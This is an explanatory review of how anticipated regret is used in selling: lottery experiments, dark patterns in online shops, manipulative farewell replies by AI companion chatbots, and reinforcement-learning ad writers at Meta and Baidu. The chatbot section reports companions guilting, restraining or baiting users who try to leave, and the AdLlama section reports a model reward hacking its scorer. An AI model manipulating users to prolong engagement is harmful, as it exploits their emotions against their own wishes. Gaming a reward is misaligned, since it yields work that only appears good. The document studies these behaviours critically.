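None of these trials compared a regret lottery with an identical lottery that didn't tell non-participants whether they would have won. *Limits on Regret as a Tool for Incentive Design* (Araujo, Imas and Wilson, 2024) made that comparison in the laboratory with 320 students. The students could enter a draw with prizes of up to $250 and an average payout of 61 cents, or take a cash offer. Half had a ticket printed at their desk, so they could see whether it would have won even if they took the cash. The others got a ticket only if they entered. Each student stated the largest cash offer they would turn down to enter.

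Some students made a single decision that applied to all 30 draws. On average, they valued the regret lottery at 64.5% of its expected payout and the ordinary one at 58.5%. Regret theory predicts a gap in this direction, but chance alone would produce one at least this large about 30% of the time.

The other students made a new decision before each draw, and the result reversed. In the first round, they valued the regret lottery at 81.3% of its payout and the ordinary one at 92.3%. Araujo and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the students could learn. Someone with a printed ticket can take the cash and still see how often her numbers come up without entering, while someone without one has to enter to find out. The gap narrowed as the students gained experience, and over all 30 rounds it was too small to distinguish from chance.

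The effect also depended on how tickets were assigned. When students got a new random ticket before every draw, they valued the regret lottery about as highly as the ordinary one. When groups of five shared a ticket, as neighbours share a postcode, the regret lottery did worst over the whole session. In a repeat of the experiment with 981 people online, regret had no detectable effect, whether people decided once or many times. Araujo and colleagues suspect that the online participants paid less attention.

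### Expected regret and later behaviour

Much larger bodies of data link anticipated regret to behaviour, but most of the data come from questionnaires. Tracy Sandberg and Mark Conner pooled such studies in 2008 and found a correlation of 0.47 between the regret people expected and their intentions. Noel Brewer and colleagues pooled 81 studies of health behaviour in 2016 and found a correlation of 0.50 with intentions but only 0.29 with what people did, so expected regret accounts for about 8% of the differences in behaviour. Even so, according to an encyclopedia entry on *regret aversion*, expected regret predicted intentions and behaviour better than other anticipated negative emotions or people's assessments of risk did.

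These correlations don't prove that making people think about regret changes what they do. Someone who already means to get a flu jab will naturally say she would regret missing it, so the intention may cause the expected regret. People who look after their health may also score high on both.

A Scottish trial by Ronan O'Carroll and colleagues (2015) tested whether asking people about regret changes what they do. It randomly divided 60,000 people who were due to receive a home test for bowel cancer, and one group also received a questionnaire that asked how much they would regret not doing the test. That group returned the test at almost the same rate as people who got no questionnaire. Two questions on paper are a weak prompt, but a line in a marketing email is also weak.

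### Buying now or waiting

In his classic 1992 experiments on shopping, Itamar Simonson asked some consumers to consider, before they chose, how they would feel if their decision turned out to be wrong. This made them more likely to buy an item in a current sale instead of waiting for a possibly better sale, and to choose an expensive, well-known brand over a cheaper, unfamiliar one. A bad result is easier to forgive after a conventional choice, because other people would have chosen the same. An unknown shop that makes its visitors think about regret may therefore send them to a famous competitor.

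The timing of purchases also fits regret theory. Coupon use rises slightly just before the expiry date, and Inman and Leigh McAlister found that a statistical model of supermarket sales explained this better when it included a term for regret. But the data don't record what shoppers felt, and the rise could also come from people who had put off shopping.

The shoe shop's discount message brings to mind only the regret of waiting, which can be enough to change the shopper's decision. Suppose the running shoes are worth €90 to her if she still likes them tomorrow and €40 if she doesn't, with an even chance of each. If she orders tonight at €64, she either gains €26 or loses €24, for an average gain of €1. If she waits, she buys at €80 only if she still likes them, so she either gains €10 or breaks even. That is an average gain of €5, so she should wait.

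Now suppose that each euro she loses by choosing wrongly adds 75 cents of regret. If she waits and still likes the shoes, she will regret missing the €16 discount, which lowers the average value of waiting by €6, to −€1. If she considers only this regret, ordering tonight looks better. But if she orders and then goes off the shoes, she will regret wasting €24, which lowers the average value of ordering by €9, to −€8. Counting both regrets, she should still wait.

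Marketers often call this appeal fear of missing out, but in psychology the term has a more social meaning. Andrew Przybylski and colleagues, who developed the standard questionnaire in 2013, used it for a pervasive worry that other people are having rewarding experiences without you. Regret requires a choice, whereas someone can fear missing out on a party she wasn't invited to. The Postcode Lottery combines the two, because a non-player regrets her own decision while her neighbours celebrate. A shop tries for the same combination when it shows how many people have just bought an item, and a chatbot can do so by hinting at what a user will miss if she leaves. The questionnaire shows who worries most about missing out, but it doesn't measure how much a particular message changes anyone's behaviour.

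### When regret works against the seller

People can also regret buying, which is the most direct problem for a seller. *Anticipated Regret, Risk Perception, or Both* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of 373 Macau residents about 13 types of gambling, in which those who expected more regret had less intention to gamble. This is also a correlation, but in the opposite direction to the one a lottery organiser wants. People who fear making the wrong choice may also put off deciding or not decide at all. Price guarantees can help a shop, because a customer who can claim the difference has less reason to fear finding the item cheaper elsewhere.

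The regret people anticipate also depends on how far ahead they look. *Repenting Hyperopia*, a study of consumers who deny themselves too much, examined choices between options such as work and pleasure. It found that guilt about indulging fades with time, while the sense of having missed out persists and often grows. Imagining how they would feel soon afterwards led people to choose restraint, while imagining the distant future led them to indulge, including in real choices. A travel company would therefore do better to ask customers how they will remember this summer in ten years than how they will feel about the bill next week.

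Missing one offer can also put people off the next. Orit Tykocinski and colleagues named this inaction inertia in 1995. In one of their scenarios, a ski pass that normally cost $100 was available for $90. People were less likely to want it if they had earlier missed a chance to buy it for $40 than if they had missed it at $80.

Tykocinski suggests that buying at $90 would remind people of the much better deal they passed up, so they avoid the regret by not buying. Other researchers think the earlier price simply makes $90 look like poor value. Both explanations could be true. Much of the evidence comes from imagined purchases.

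The running-shoe shop could run into the same problem. If the shopper lets the 20% discount lapse and gets a 5% offer the following week, the shoes cost €76. That is less than the full price, but €12 more than she would have paid with the first discount. The more strongly the shop warned her about the first deadline, the better she will remember what she missed. If the shop compared messages by counting purchases over two days, it would see the extra sales from the warning but miss any sales it lost later as a result.

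### Regret after the purchase

People often overestimate how much regret they will feel. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2004) asked commuters to imagine missing a train, and the commuters predicted more regret if they missed it by one minute than by five. Commuters who had missed a train felt about the same regret in both cases, and less than the others had predicted, partly because they blamed circumstances more than themselves. If the same is true of expired discounts, a deadline message works partly by making people fear a regret that most of them would hardly feel.

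Buying under pressure could lead to more regret than buying calmly, because people regret how they decided as well as how things turned out. In research that Zeelenberg and Pieters describe, people felt more regret when they had acted against their own intentions, even if the result was no worse. That would apply to a compulsive buyer who has resolved to stop, even if she likes what she bought. But a deadline may reduce regret by giving the buyer an excuse, since people feel less regret about decisions they can justify.

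Pressure may also intensify regret. *Acute stress amplifies experienced and anticipated regret in counterfactual decision-making* reports an experiment in which 30 young people took a cold-water stress test while someone watched and judged them, and another 30 did an easier task. In a decision game afterwards, the stressed group showed stronger anticipated and experienced regret. A promotional email is far less stressful, so the result is only weak evidence about shopping.

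None of these studies compared customers who bought under pressure with similar customers who bought the same thing without it. That comparison would show how much regret the pressure adds. It would also have to account for returns policies, because a generous one can make customers less satisfied with what they bought. Gilbert and Jane Ebert found in 2002 that people prefer choices they can reverse but are more satisfied with ones they can't, perhaps because the chance to change their minds keeps them thinking about the alternative.

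The evidence is better on what customers do after they regret a choice. In studies of people who were unhappy with a service, regret predicted switching to another provider, while disappointment predicted complaining. Customers who felt more regret also tended to talk less about the experience, probably because they blamed themselves. A company that looks for harm in its complaints will therefore miss many customers who regret buying.

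What people regret also depends on when they are asked. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec showed in 1995 that in the short run people tend to regret what they did, but when they look back over their lives they tend to regret what they failed to do. A survey the morning after a sale would probably find customers who wish they had kept their money, while one several years later might find more people who wish they had bought a plane ticket they passed up.

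## Countdown timers, low-stock notices and other pressure in shops, subscriptions and chatbots

Online shops, subscription services and chatbots pressure people with a fairly small set of techniques, most of which rely on loss aversion or anticipated regret. Critics call many of them dark patterns, meaning interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. Dark patterns can be truthful, and a low-stock notice that is useful on one site can be a trick on another.

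### The devices and how they work

A countdown timer next to a discount exploits anticipated regret. The running-shoe shopper knows that if she waits, she will see the higher price tomorrow, and the clock gives her less time to think of the unworn shoes in the cupboard. Some shops put the timer on the basket and warn that the basket will expire in ten minutes. This relies more on loss aversion, since she has already chosen her size and may think of the shoes as hers. Other shops say only that a sale "ends soon", so she can't tell how long she can safely wait.

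A low-stock notice such as "Only 3 left" implies that a shopper who waits could lose the chance to buy the item, even if she is willing to pay more next week. A high-demand notice suggests that other shoppers want it too, and they may know something about the product and may buy it first. Some shops also report what those shoppers are doing, for example that 35 of them have the item in their baskets, which adds the fear of missing out.

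Pop-up windows that offer a discount in exchange for an email address often have a refusal button with wording like "No thanks, I like paying full price". Brignull called this confirmshaming. It moves the loss framing from the offer to the refusal, so a shopper who wants to close the window has to click on a sentence saying she enjoys losing money. This is mildly embarrassing even though nobody is watching, and she can avoid it by accepting the offer.

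Cancellation pages that list what a subscriber will lose have an advantage over most loss-framed advertising, because she already has the free delivery or the saved playlists, so her reference point includes them. The ringtone seller's customers likewise used a coupon more often when they had held it for six weeks. Such a list can help someone who had forgotten a benefit she uses. It becomes pressure when the company repeats it over several pages and makes it hard to find how to cancel, which was one of the American government's complaints about Amazon Prime.

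A company that sets an expiry date on loyalty points creates the loss it then warns customers about. Apps do the same with streaks, which count how many days in a row someone has used the app and reset to zero after a missed day. A streak costs the company nothing and gets harder to give up the longer it lasts, so it puts the most pressure on the most regular users. Someone learning Spanish may be grateful for that pressure, but someone trying to spend less time on a shopping app probably won't be.

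### How common they are

The first large count came from Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*. They started with about 361,000 of the world's most popular websites, used software to pick out the shops, and kept those in English. They then built a crawler, a program that visits websites automatically. On each site it looked for up to five product pages, chose a size or colour, put the product in the basket and headed for the checkout. It found product pages on 11,286 sites.

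The crawler saved every piece of text it found, about 13 million in all. After removing duplicates, the researchers used software to sort the remaining 1.3 million into 10,277 groups of similar wording. One researcher read through the groups and marked 1,768 that might contain dark patterns, and the team then checked the websites behind them to decide which did.

They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the shops. Popular shops were more likely to have them. The six kinds in the table made up about 90% of the total. All six pressure people through loss, regret, shame or the example of other shoppers.

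| Device | Times found | Sites | Shown to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stock notice | 632 | 581 | 17 |
| Countdown timer | 393 | 361 | 157 |
| Message about other shoppers' activity | 313 | 264 | 29 |
| Refusal button that shames the user | 169 | 164 | Not applicable |
| "Ends soon" message without a date | 88 | 84 | Not tested |
| High-demand notice | 47 | 43 | Not tested |

The researchers tested the timers by having the crawler take screenshots of each site every four hours for five days. They counted a timer as false if it restarted with the same offer, or if it ran out and the offer remained available. By this test, 40% of the timers were false. The true share could be higher, because five days is too short to catch a false deadline set for the following week.

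The low count of false stock notices is weak evidence that they are rare. Mathur and colleagues set aside every site where the number in stock stayed the same between visits, and looked for suspicious changes on the rest. They found false notices on 17 sites. The number fell on a fixed schedule on 16 of them and was random on the other. For messages about other shoppers, they could only check those that the site's code produced in the visitor's own browser, so they would have missed a shop that made up its numbers on its own server.

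They also found pressure that misleads without a false number. One shoe shop, 6pm.com, told visitors "You just missed it" about every sold-out product, even those that had been out of stock for days. The message can make a visitor feel regret she has no reason to feel, and she may then be quicker to buy another pair. Of the 47 high-demand notices, 38 appeared regardless of the product.

Some shops got these messages from outside companies. The researchers identified 22 companies that supplied ready-made dark patterns, two of which openly advertised deceptive messages. Eight of the 17 sites with false stock numbers used such add-ons. A small shop's owner could install one in a few minutes without testing whether it increased sales, so a tactic's popularity is weak evidence that it works.

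The 11% figure is too low as an estimate of how many shops use dark patterns, and too high as an estimate of how many deceive customers. It leaves out patterns that rely on colour or layout, and in a trial the crawler reached the checkout from only 66 of 100 product pages. Because the crawl stopped at the checkout, it also missed cancellation pages, expiring points and streaks. But the count includes timers that may have been accurate. The researchers could show deception on 183 sites, or 1.6% of the shops they visited. The list of sites dates from August 2018, and many will have changed since.

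Official reviews have reported much higher figures. In July 2024, two international networks of regulators announced the results of joint sweeps, in which many authorities check websites and apps during the same period. According to a law firm's summary, Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC and Consumer Protection Networks Review Use of Dark Patterns* (2024), the consumer protection network found at least one dark pattern on about 76% of the sites and apps it examined and more than one on nearly 67%. The privacy network found at least one on about 97%. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, took part in both sweeps and said that neither determined whether any of the designs were illegal.

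This doesn't mean dark patterns became seven times as common in five years, because the sweeps covered apps as well as websites, and the privacy authorities were looking for designs that get people to give away personal data. The headline figures also combine every kind of dark pattern, so a site with a false timer counts the same as one with a confusing privacy menu.

### How much they change what people accept

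Counting dark patterns shows that companies use them, but finding out how they affect people takes an experiment. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) ran two for *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, using large samples of American adults chosen to resemble the online population. Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results under the same title to California's privacy regulator.

In the first experiment, participants spent ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their views on privacy. The researchers then told them, falsely, that their answers showed heightened concern about privacy and that they had been signed up for a data protection plan. The plan would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee, and participants could accept or decline it. The researchers explained the deception at the end.

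One group saw a plain choice. A second group saw mild dark patterns. The accept button was labelled "recommended", and the alternative, "Other options", led to a refusal worded as not wanting to protect one's data or credit history. A third group saw the same screens, but anyone who still refused had to get through up to three pages of information, each with a ten-second countdown, and a last request to reconsider. These countdowns delayed people rather than hurrying them, so they aren't evidence about the timers in shops.

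| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who left as refusals | Expressed anger | Left the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% | 5.7% | Not given |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% | 12.8% | 11.1% |

The mild version more than doubled acceptance with almost no loss of goodwill. The aggressive one nearly quadrupled acceptance, but doubled the share of people who expressed anger and led one person in nine to quit the survey. Only those who refused the plan were in a worse mood afterwards. Those who accepted felt no worse than anyone else, at least in the first few minutes, long before a monthly charge could appear on a card statement.

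These effects are far larger than those of loss wording alone, which moved coupon use at the ringtone seller by 1.2 percentage points. But the first experiment combined several devices, so it can't show which of them caused the effect. In the second, which had 3,777 participants, the researchers separated the devices by randomly varying both the message and the form of the buttons. The message most like those in shops told people to "ACT FAST" because only three trial memberships remained and the offer would expire in 60 seconds.

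That message, which relied most directly on scarcity and regret, had no detectable effect on whether people accepted. Luguri and Strahilevitz report that obstruction, information hidden in small grey print and a confusingly worded question worked best. These tactics made refusing difficult or kept people from understanding the choice. The confusing question asked participants whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third said yes, and half of those didn't realise they had accepted anything. Shaming and claims about how many others had accepted had moderate effects.

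The result counts against the idea that a deadline has a large effect on almost anyone who sees it, but it does not show that urgency never works. Participants had no reason to want the plan before they saw the message, unlike a shopper who already has shoes in her basket. It is also hard to believe that a digital service has only three places left. If the groups were about equal in size, each message went to roughly 750 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of two or three percentage points.

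The price of the plan made little difference. Acceptance was 19.8% at $8.99 a month and 17.3% at $38.99, a gap that could be due to chance. Strahilevitz takes this to show that dark patterns matter much more than price. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that many participants may have ignored a price they never expected to pay, since the first month was free and 74% said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it. Strahilevitz suspects that far fewer would actually have cancelled, which is how free trials make money.

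People who saw the scarcity message were in a better mood afterwards than those who saw the plain offer, possibly because the message began by congratulating them on being selected. A company that checked for harm by asking customers how they felt would have concluded that urgency made them happier.

### Whether some people are more vulnerable

Luguri and Strahilevitz predicted that dark patterns would have more effect on people with less education, and the second experiment supported this. Among participants who had not gone beyond high school, acceptance of a plan of doubtful value rose from 7.2% with the plain offer to 17.8% with dark patterns. Among those with a university degree, it rose from 17.8% to 22%. The less educated group was the most likely to decline the plain offer, and even with dark patterns it accepted less often than the graduates.

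In the first experiment, after the researchers controlled for income and other differences, the education gap appeared only with the mild dark patterns. Pressure strong enough to wear down almost anyone may affect all groups about equally.

A more recent experiment found less variation. In *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that people in all groups were susceptible, with only weak evidence that income, education or age made much difference. They conclude that the law should protect everyone, not just certain groups. Dark patterns also worked less well when people had to take a separate step to pay, so the danger is greatest on sites that store card details and can complete a sale with one click. Neither of Luguri and Strahilevitz's offers required payment on the spot, which may partly explain their large effects.

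*Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* argues that digital vulnerability is universal because sellers collect the data and design the setting, which gives them more power than buyers. On this view, a highly educated shopper is as exposed as anyone else, since the seller can adapt to her too.

Others maintain that the harm is concentrated among vulnerable people. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024) holds that consumers in vulnerable circumstances are more likely to suffer from subscription traps and pressure selling. University of Auckland's *New Zealand law lags where dark patterns target the vulnerable* (2026) reports on an article by Gardner and Yuvaraj, who discuss games that urge children to buy add-ons before a countdown ends, advertisers that encourage people with little financial knowledge to buy digital assets, and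 egg-freezing companies that target women anxious about their fertility. One New Zealand gamer described spending about $16,000 on loot boxes, paid packages with random contents. These cases show that serious harm happens, but not how often.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because how easily someone is influenced is a separate question from how badly they are hurt. Suppose a dark pattern gets one in ten people at every income level to accept an unwanted subscription at $38.99 a month. A well-paid engineer who accepts has wasted some money, while someone living from one payday to the next may miss a bill.

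Age, income and education are also crude measures. The compulsive buyer who orders at one in the morning could be a well-paid graduate of any age, and she would not show up in an average over graduates. An experiment can find no difference between broad groups even when individuals differ greatly, and software with access to purchase records might find those individual differences.

### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

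AI companions are chatbots that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so most of them gain when users stay longer. These apps pressure users through conversation, and one convenient moment to do so is when the user says goodbye.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three datasets, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share rose with conversation length to more than half in the longest ones. Most users just close the app, but the most involved ones often say they are leaving.

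The researchers then audited six popular companion apps, testing 200 farewells on each. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to simulate the users. It chatted with each companion for four messages, then sent a standard farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers classified the replies, counting a reply as manipulative if it used any of six tactics, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, claiming that the chatbot would suffer, or ignoring the farewell.

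| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

An earlier version of the paper put the overall share at 43%, a figure that still circulates. The revised version gives 37%, and Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the study, says "over one-third". The 37% figure covers only five of the apps and leaves out Flourish, a wellbeing app that the researchers included in the study because they expected it to behave better. With Flourish, the share across all 1,200 farewells was 31%.

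The tactic most relevant to regret is the missed-opportunity hook, which hints at something the user will miss by leaving. In one of the paper's examples, the chatbot says it took a selfie today and asks whether the user wants to see it. These hooks appeared in 58 of the 374 manipulative replies, and in about 6% of the farewells on the five apps. Complaints that the user was leaving too early were more than twice as common.

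De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work in three experiments with about 3,450 American adults (3,300 in the paper's abstract). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a language-model companion called Jessie. The experimenters then told them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

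The table shows what they did next. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent | Intent to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Missed-opportunity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
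| Restraint ("Grabs you by the arm before you can leave") | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond ("You're just going to leave?") | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neglect ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the polite goodbye. The study's best-known result, that manipulation raises engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times, applies only to the missed-opportunity hook and only to the number of messages. The hook increased messages by 3.37, which is more than 14 times the 0.23 that people sent after a polite goodbye. With the other four tactics, people sent four to seven times as many messages as after a polite goodbye. The hook kept people for about 80 extra seconds, and the other tactics kept them for roughly 25 to 50.

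The hook's effect is as large as it is partly because anyone curious about the "one more thing" has to write back to find out, while the polite goodbye gives people nothing to answer. The experiment had no group in which Jessie ended with a friendly question, such as what the user was having for dinner, which might also have kept some people talking. Part of the effect could therefore come from leaving the conversation open rather than from manipulation.

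The researchers asked participants how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why the missed-opportunity hook led people to write more messages and stay longer. Anger helped explain why all five manipulative replies led people to write more, but not why they stayed longer, a pattern that fits short, irritated answers. Neither guilt nor enjoyment helped explain either effect. Because participants rated their feelings only after the chat had ended, the results link curiosity and anger to continued chatting but can't prove that they caused it.

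The researchers found similar evidence when they read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. Everyone who received the hook showed curiosity, and only 4% reacted negatively, compared with a third of those who received the restraint message. Many were polite even to a chatbot that had just pretended to grab them by the arm, and one offered to come back after eight that evening. Three quarters of the people in these conversations repeated that they wanted to leave, but a measure of success based on message counts would have classed them as engaged because they were still writing.

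A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the missed-opportunity hook and found that it worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it evidently doesn't need a relationship. Guilt might need one, and neither experiment gave participants much chance to form one. In the Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), De Freitas described earlier research in which about half of Replika users had romantic relationships with their companions. A message about being left alone could be much harder for someone in such a relationship to ignore than for a paid participant who had met Jessie fifteen minutes earlier.

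Intent to quit also rose unevenly, with a large increase for restraint and neglect and a moderate one for pressure to respond. Complaints about leaving too soon had no clear effect on it, and neither did the missed-opportunity hook. The hook also didn't make people more inclined to warn others about the app, although they recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. It held people longest but was among the least risky tactics for the company, much as the mild dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment raised acceptance without making people angry.

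Recognizing manipulation may still offer some protection. According to the 2026 announcement, people who perceived an intent to manipulate were less likely to stay in the chat out of curiosity. Users who meet the same hook every evening might learn to see through it, or they might learn that what the chatbot is holding back is sometimes worth hearing. An experiment with a single goodbye can't show which happens, or whether people later regretted the time they spent.

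The study also doesn't establish whether anyone designed these replies. De Freitas and colleagues name several possible sources, including developers' instructions and the way the models were trained or optimised, but don't determine which were responsible. Flourish produced none of these replies, which they take as a sign that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour. But Flourish is only one app, and its underlying model may also differ from the others'. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters, so some of the clingy replies could reflect what a character's creator wanted, such as a jealous boyfriend. Telling these explanations apart would require the instructions behind each character and the companies' training records.

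## How automated advertising writes, tests and selects messages

The records that would explain the companion apps' replies are private. More is public about advertising, because Meta and the Chinese search company Baidu have described how they train language models to write ads. The software behind the shoe shop's emails shows messages, records responses and then shows the most successful messages more often. Language models add to this process by writing the messages, and engineers can retrain the models on the results.

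Shifting traffic to the messages that perform best is only a way to choose among messages that already exist. A shop could test two emails about running shoes for a year and still have only those two. Retraining the software on the results changes what it writes next, so wording that did well for one product can turn up in ads for thousands of others.

### Telling two versions apart

In an A/B test, software shows each person one of two versions of a message at random and compares the results. Most advertisers compare click-through rates, meaning clicks divided by views. Suppose version A gets clicks on 3.1% of its views in the long run and version B on 3.3%. After 1,000 views each, the expected counts are 31 clicks for A and 33 for B, a gap so small that chance can easily put A ahead.

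The number of views that each version needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_B − p_A)²

where p_A and p_B are the long-run rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms: if the versions were equally good, the test would report a difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. For 3.1% and 3.3%, n is about 121,000, so the whole test takes more than 240,000 views.

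The number is so large because the formula divides by the square of the difference, which means that halving the difference roughly quadruples the views needed. The ringtone seller would have needed far fewer people because the difference between its two messages was six times as large.

An ad with a million views a day collects 240,000 in about six hours, but a shop whose ads get 500 views a day needs 16 months and may have stopped selling the shoes by then. With about 750 views per version, the shop could detect a jump from 3% to 6%, but rewording an ad rarely has that much effect. Testing many versions can also produce false results, since a company that compares its original with 20 equally good rewordings should expect one of them to look better or worse by luck alone.

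A large platform can get around these limits by pooling results from many advertisers. The small shop then uses wording that worked for other advertisers' products, without testing it on its own customers.

### Shifting traffic during the test

An A/B test loses clicks because half the views go to the weaker version. In the example, the loss is 121,000 × 0.002, or about 240 clicks. Bandit algorithms reduce this loss by moving traffic toward the version that is doing better as results come in.

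One widely used method, Thompson sampling, goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson. For each version i, the software counts the views that led to a click, sᵢ, and those that didn't, fᵢ. Before each new view it draws a random number for every version:

θᵢ ~ Beta(1 + sᵢ, 1 + fᵢ)

For each version of a message, a Beta distribution describes which click-through rates are plausible given the counts of views and clicks. The distribution is wide when there are few views and narrows as views accumulate. The software draws a random rate from each version's distribution, shows the version with the highest draw, records the response and repeats the process.

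After 1,000 views each, A has 31 clicks and B has 33. B has the higher draw about 60% of the time, so A still gets about 40% of the traffic. If each version had 100,000 views and the same click rates, B would have the higher draw more than 99% of the time. The algorithm splits traffic more evenly when there is little evidence and sends more of it to the better version as evidence grows, so nobody has to choose when to end the test.

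Because a bandit algorithm shows the losing message to few people, it gives a poorer estimate of how much better the winner is. It also favours responses that arrive quickly. If a loss-framed email brings in more orders tonight but more returns in three weeks, the algorithm will have moved most of the traffic to that email before any returns arrive. A designer can make the algorithm wait for returns, but it then learns more slowly.

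### How Meta trained AdLlama

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests rewordings of an advertiser's text. A bookshop might enter an invitation to spend the weekend with a new book and get several alternatives, which it can use, edit or ignore. The shop can run up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing ones more often.

The first model behind the tool, released in November 2023, learned to imitate a larger language model's rewrites of existing ads, which followed instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". A second version also learned from rewrites by human contractors.

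*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, AdLlama, which learned from clicks. Advertisers had long been able to enter several texts of their own for one ad. The researchers searched records of these ads for pairs of versions that had the same image, title and audience settings but different main text, and at least 2,000 views each. They marked the text with the higher click-through rate as preferred and ended up with about 7 million pairs.

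From these pairs they trained a reward model, which predicts how well a text will do. It gives each text y a score r(x, y), where x is the prompt, and the scores determine the chance that one text beats another:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the recorded winners as well as possible.

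The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it hadn't seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the difficulty may come from the records. After only 2,000 views each, a text with a long-run rate of 3.3% would beat one with a rate of 3.1% only about 64% of the time, so some of the recorded winners were probably the weaker texts. The delivery system may also have shown the two texts to somewhat different people, which would explain part of the difference in their results.

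In the last stage, the language model wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring text more likely. It maximised the average value of

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's word choices have drifted from those of a fixed reference model. The constants β and α set how heavily drift and length are penalized. A rewording raises the model's reward only if its gain in predicted clicks outweighs both penalties combined. Without the length penalty, the model tended to write ads that were too long. Neither penalty depends on whether the ad is true or good for the reader, although the drift penalty discourages text very unlike the reference model's.

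The penalties didn't fully solve the problem. After enough training, the scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, because the language model had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues used a small number of human ratings and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose an earlier version of the language model.

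### What the ten-week test found

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 17,217 American advertisers AdLlama and another 17,632 the second imitation model. The click-through rate was about 3.3% for the AdLlama group and 3.1% for the other group, a relative difference of 6.7%. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 3% of the time (p = 0.03).

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%. Without adjusting for the advertisers' past results and other characteristics, the rates were 3.44% against 3.04%, a gain of 13%. The interval is wide despite the test's 640,000 ad variations because Meta randomised advertisers, who differ enormously from one another. The 121,000-view calculation treats every view as independent, so it is far too optimistic for a test of this kind.

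The test compared two language models, so it can't show whether AdLlama beats a human copywriter. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations, 19.9 on average against 16.8, but they didn't create more ads. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The added variations also gave the delivery system more versions to choose from, which could account for some of the extra clicks.

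AdLlama went through the loop only once. It was trained on old, human-written ads and never on the results of its own, so it could not be improved by testing new kinds of appeal. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeated retraining as a next step. They scored ads by clicks because purchases, which matter more to advertisers, are too rare to give a steady signal. An ad would still have scored well if many people clicked on it but bought nothing.

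Advertisers also had to select each text before anyone saw it. This gave them a chance to reject false deadlines or embarrassing claims, although busy advertisers may not have read each one closely.

Neither the paper nor its appendix contains an analysis of which appeals AdLlama came to use more often. The extra clicks could have come from clearer descriptions, livelier questions or warnings about missing out.

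### Training on purchases at Baidu

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write search ads for Baidu and aims to increase conversions, meaning purchases or other actions an advertiser wants. A separate model predicts the share of an ad's views that will lead to both a click and a conversion. The language model writes five ads for each search, and training favours those that score above the average of the five.

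The score also rewards ads for suitable length and format, relevance, correctness, and avoiding risky material such as exaggerated claims. It penalises overused phrases because people tire of seeing the same ad.

In live traffic, RELATE's conversion rate was 9.19% higher than that of an older Baidu system. A model that only imitated selected ads beat the same system by 5.25%, so RELATE's advantage over imitation was about 3.7%. Wang and colleagues call their gain statistically significant but don't give a margin of error or say how many people took part. About 94% of RELATE's ads passed Baidu's compliance screening, compared with 83% for the imitation model.

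Wang and colleagues also trained versions without some of the rewards and compared them at the same point in training. Each row of the table adds something to the row above it.

| Training reward | Predicted conversion rate | Diversity | Correctness, relevance and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Predicted conversions added | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
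| Diversity added | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Correctness, relevance and compliance added | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
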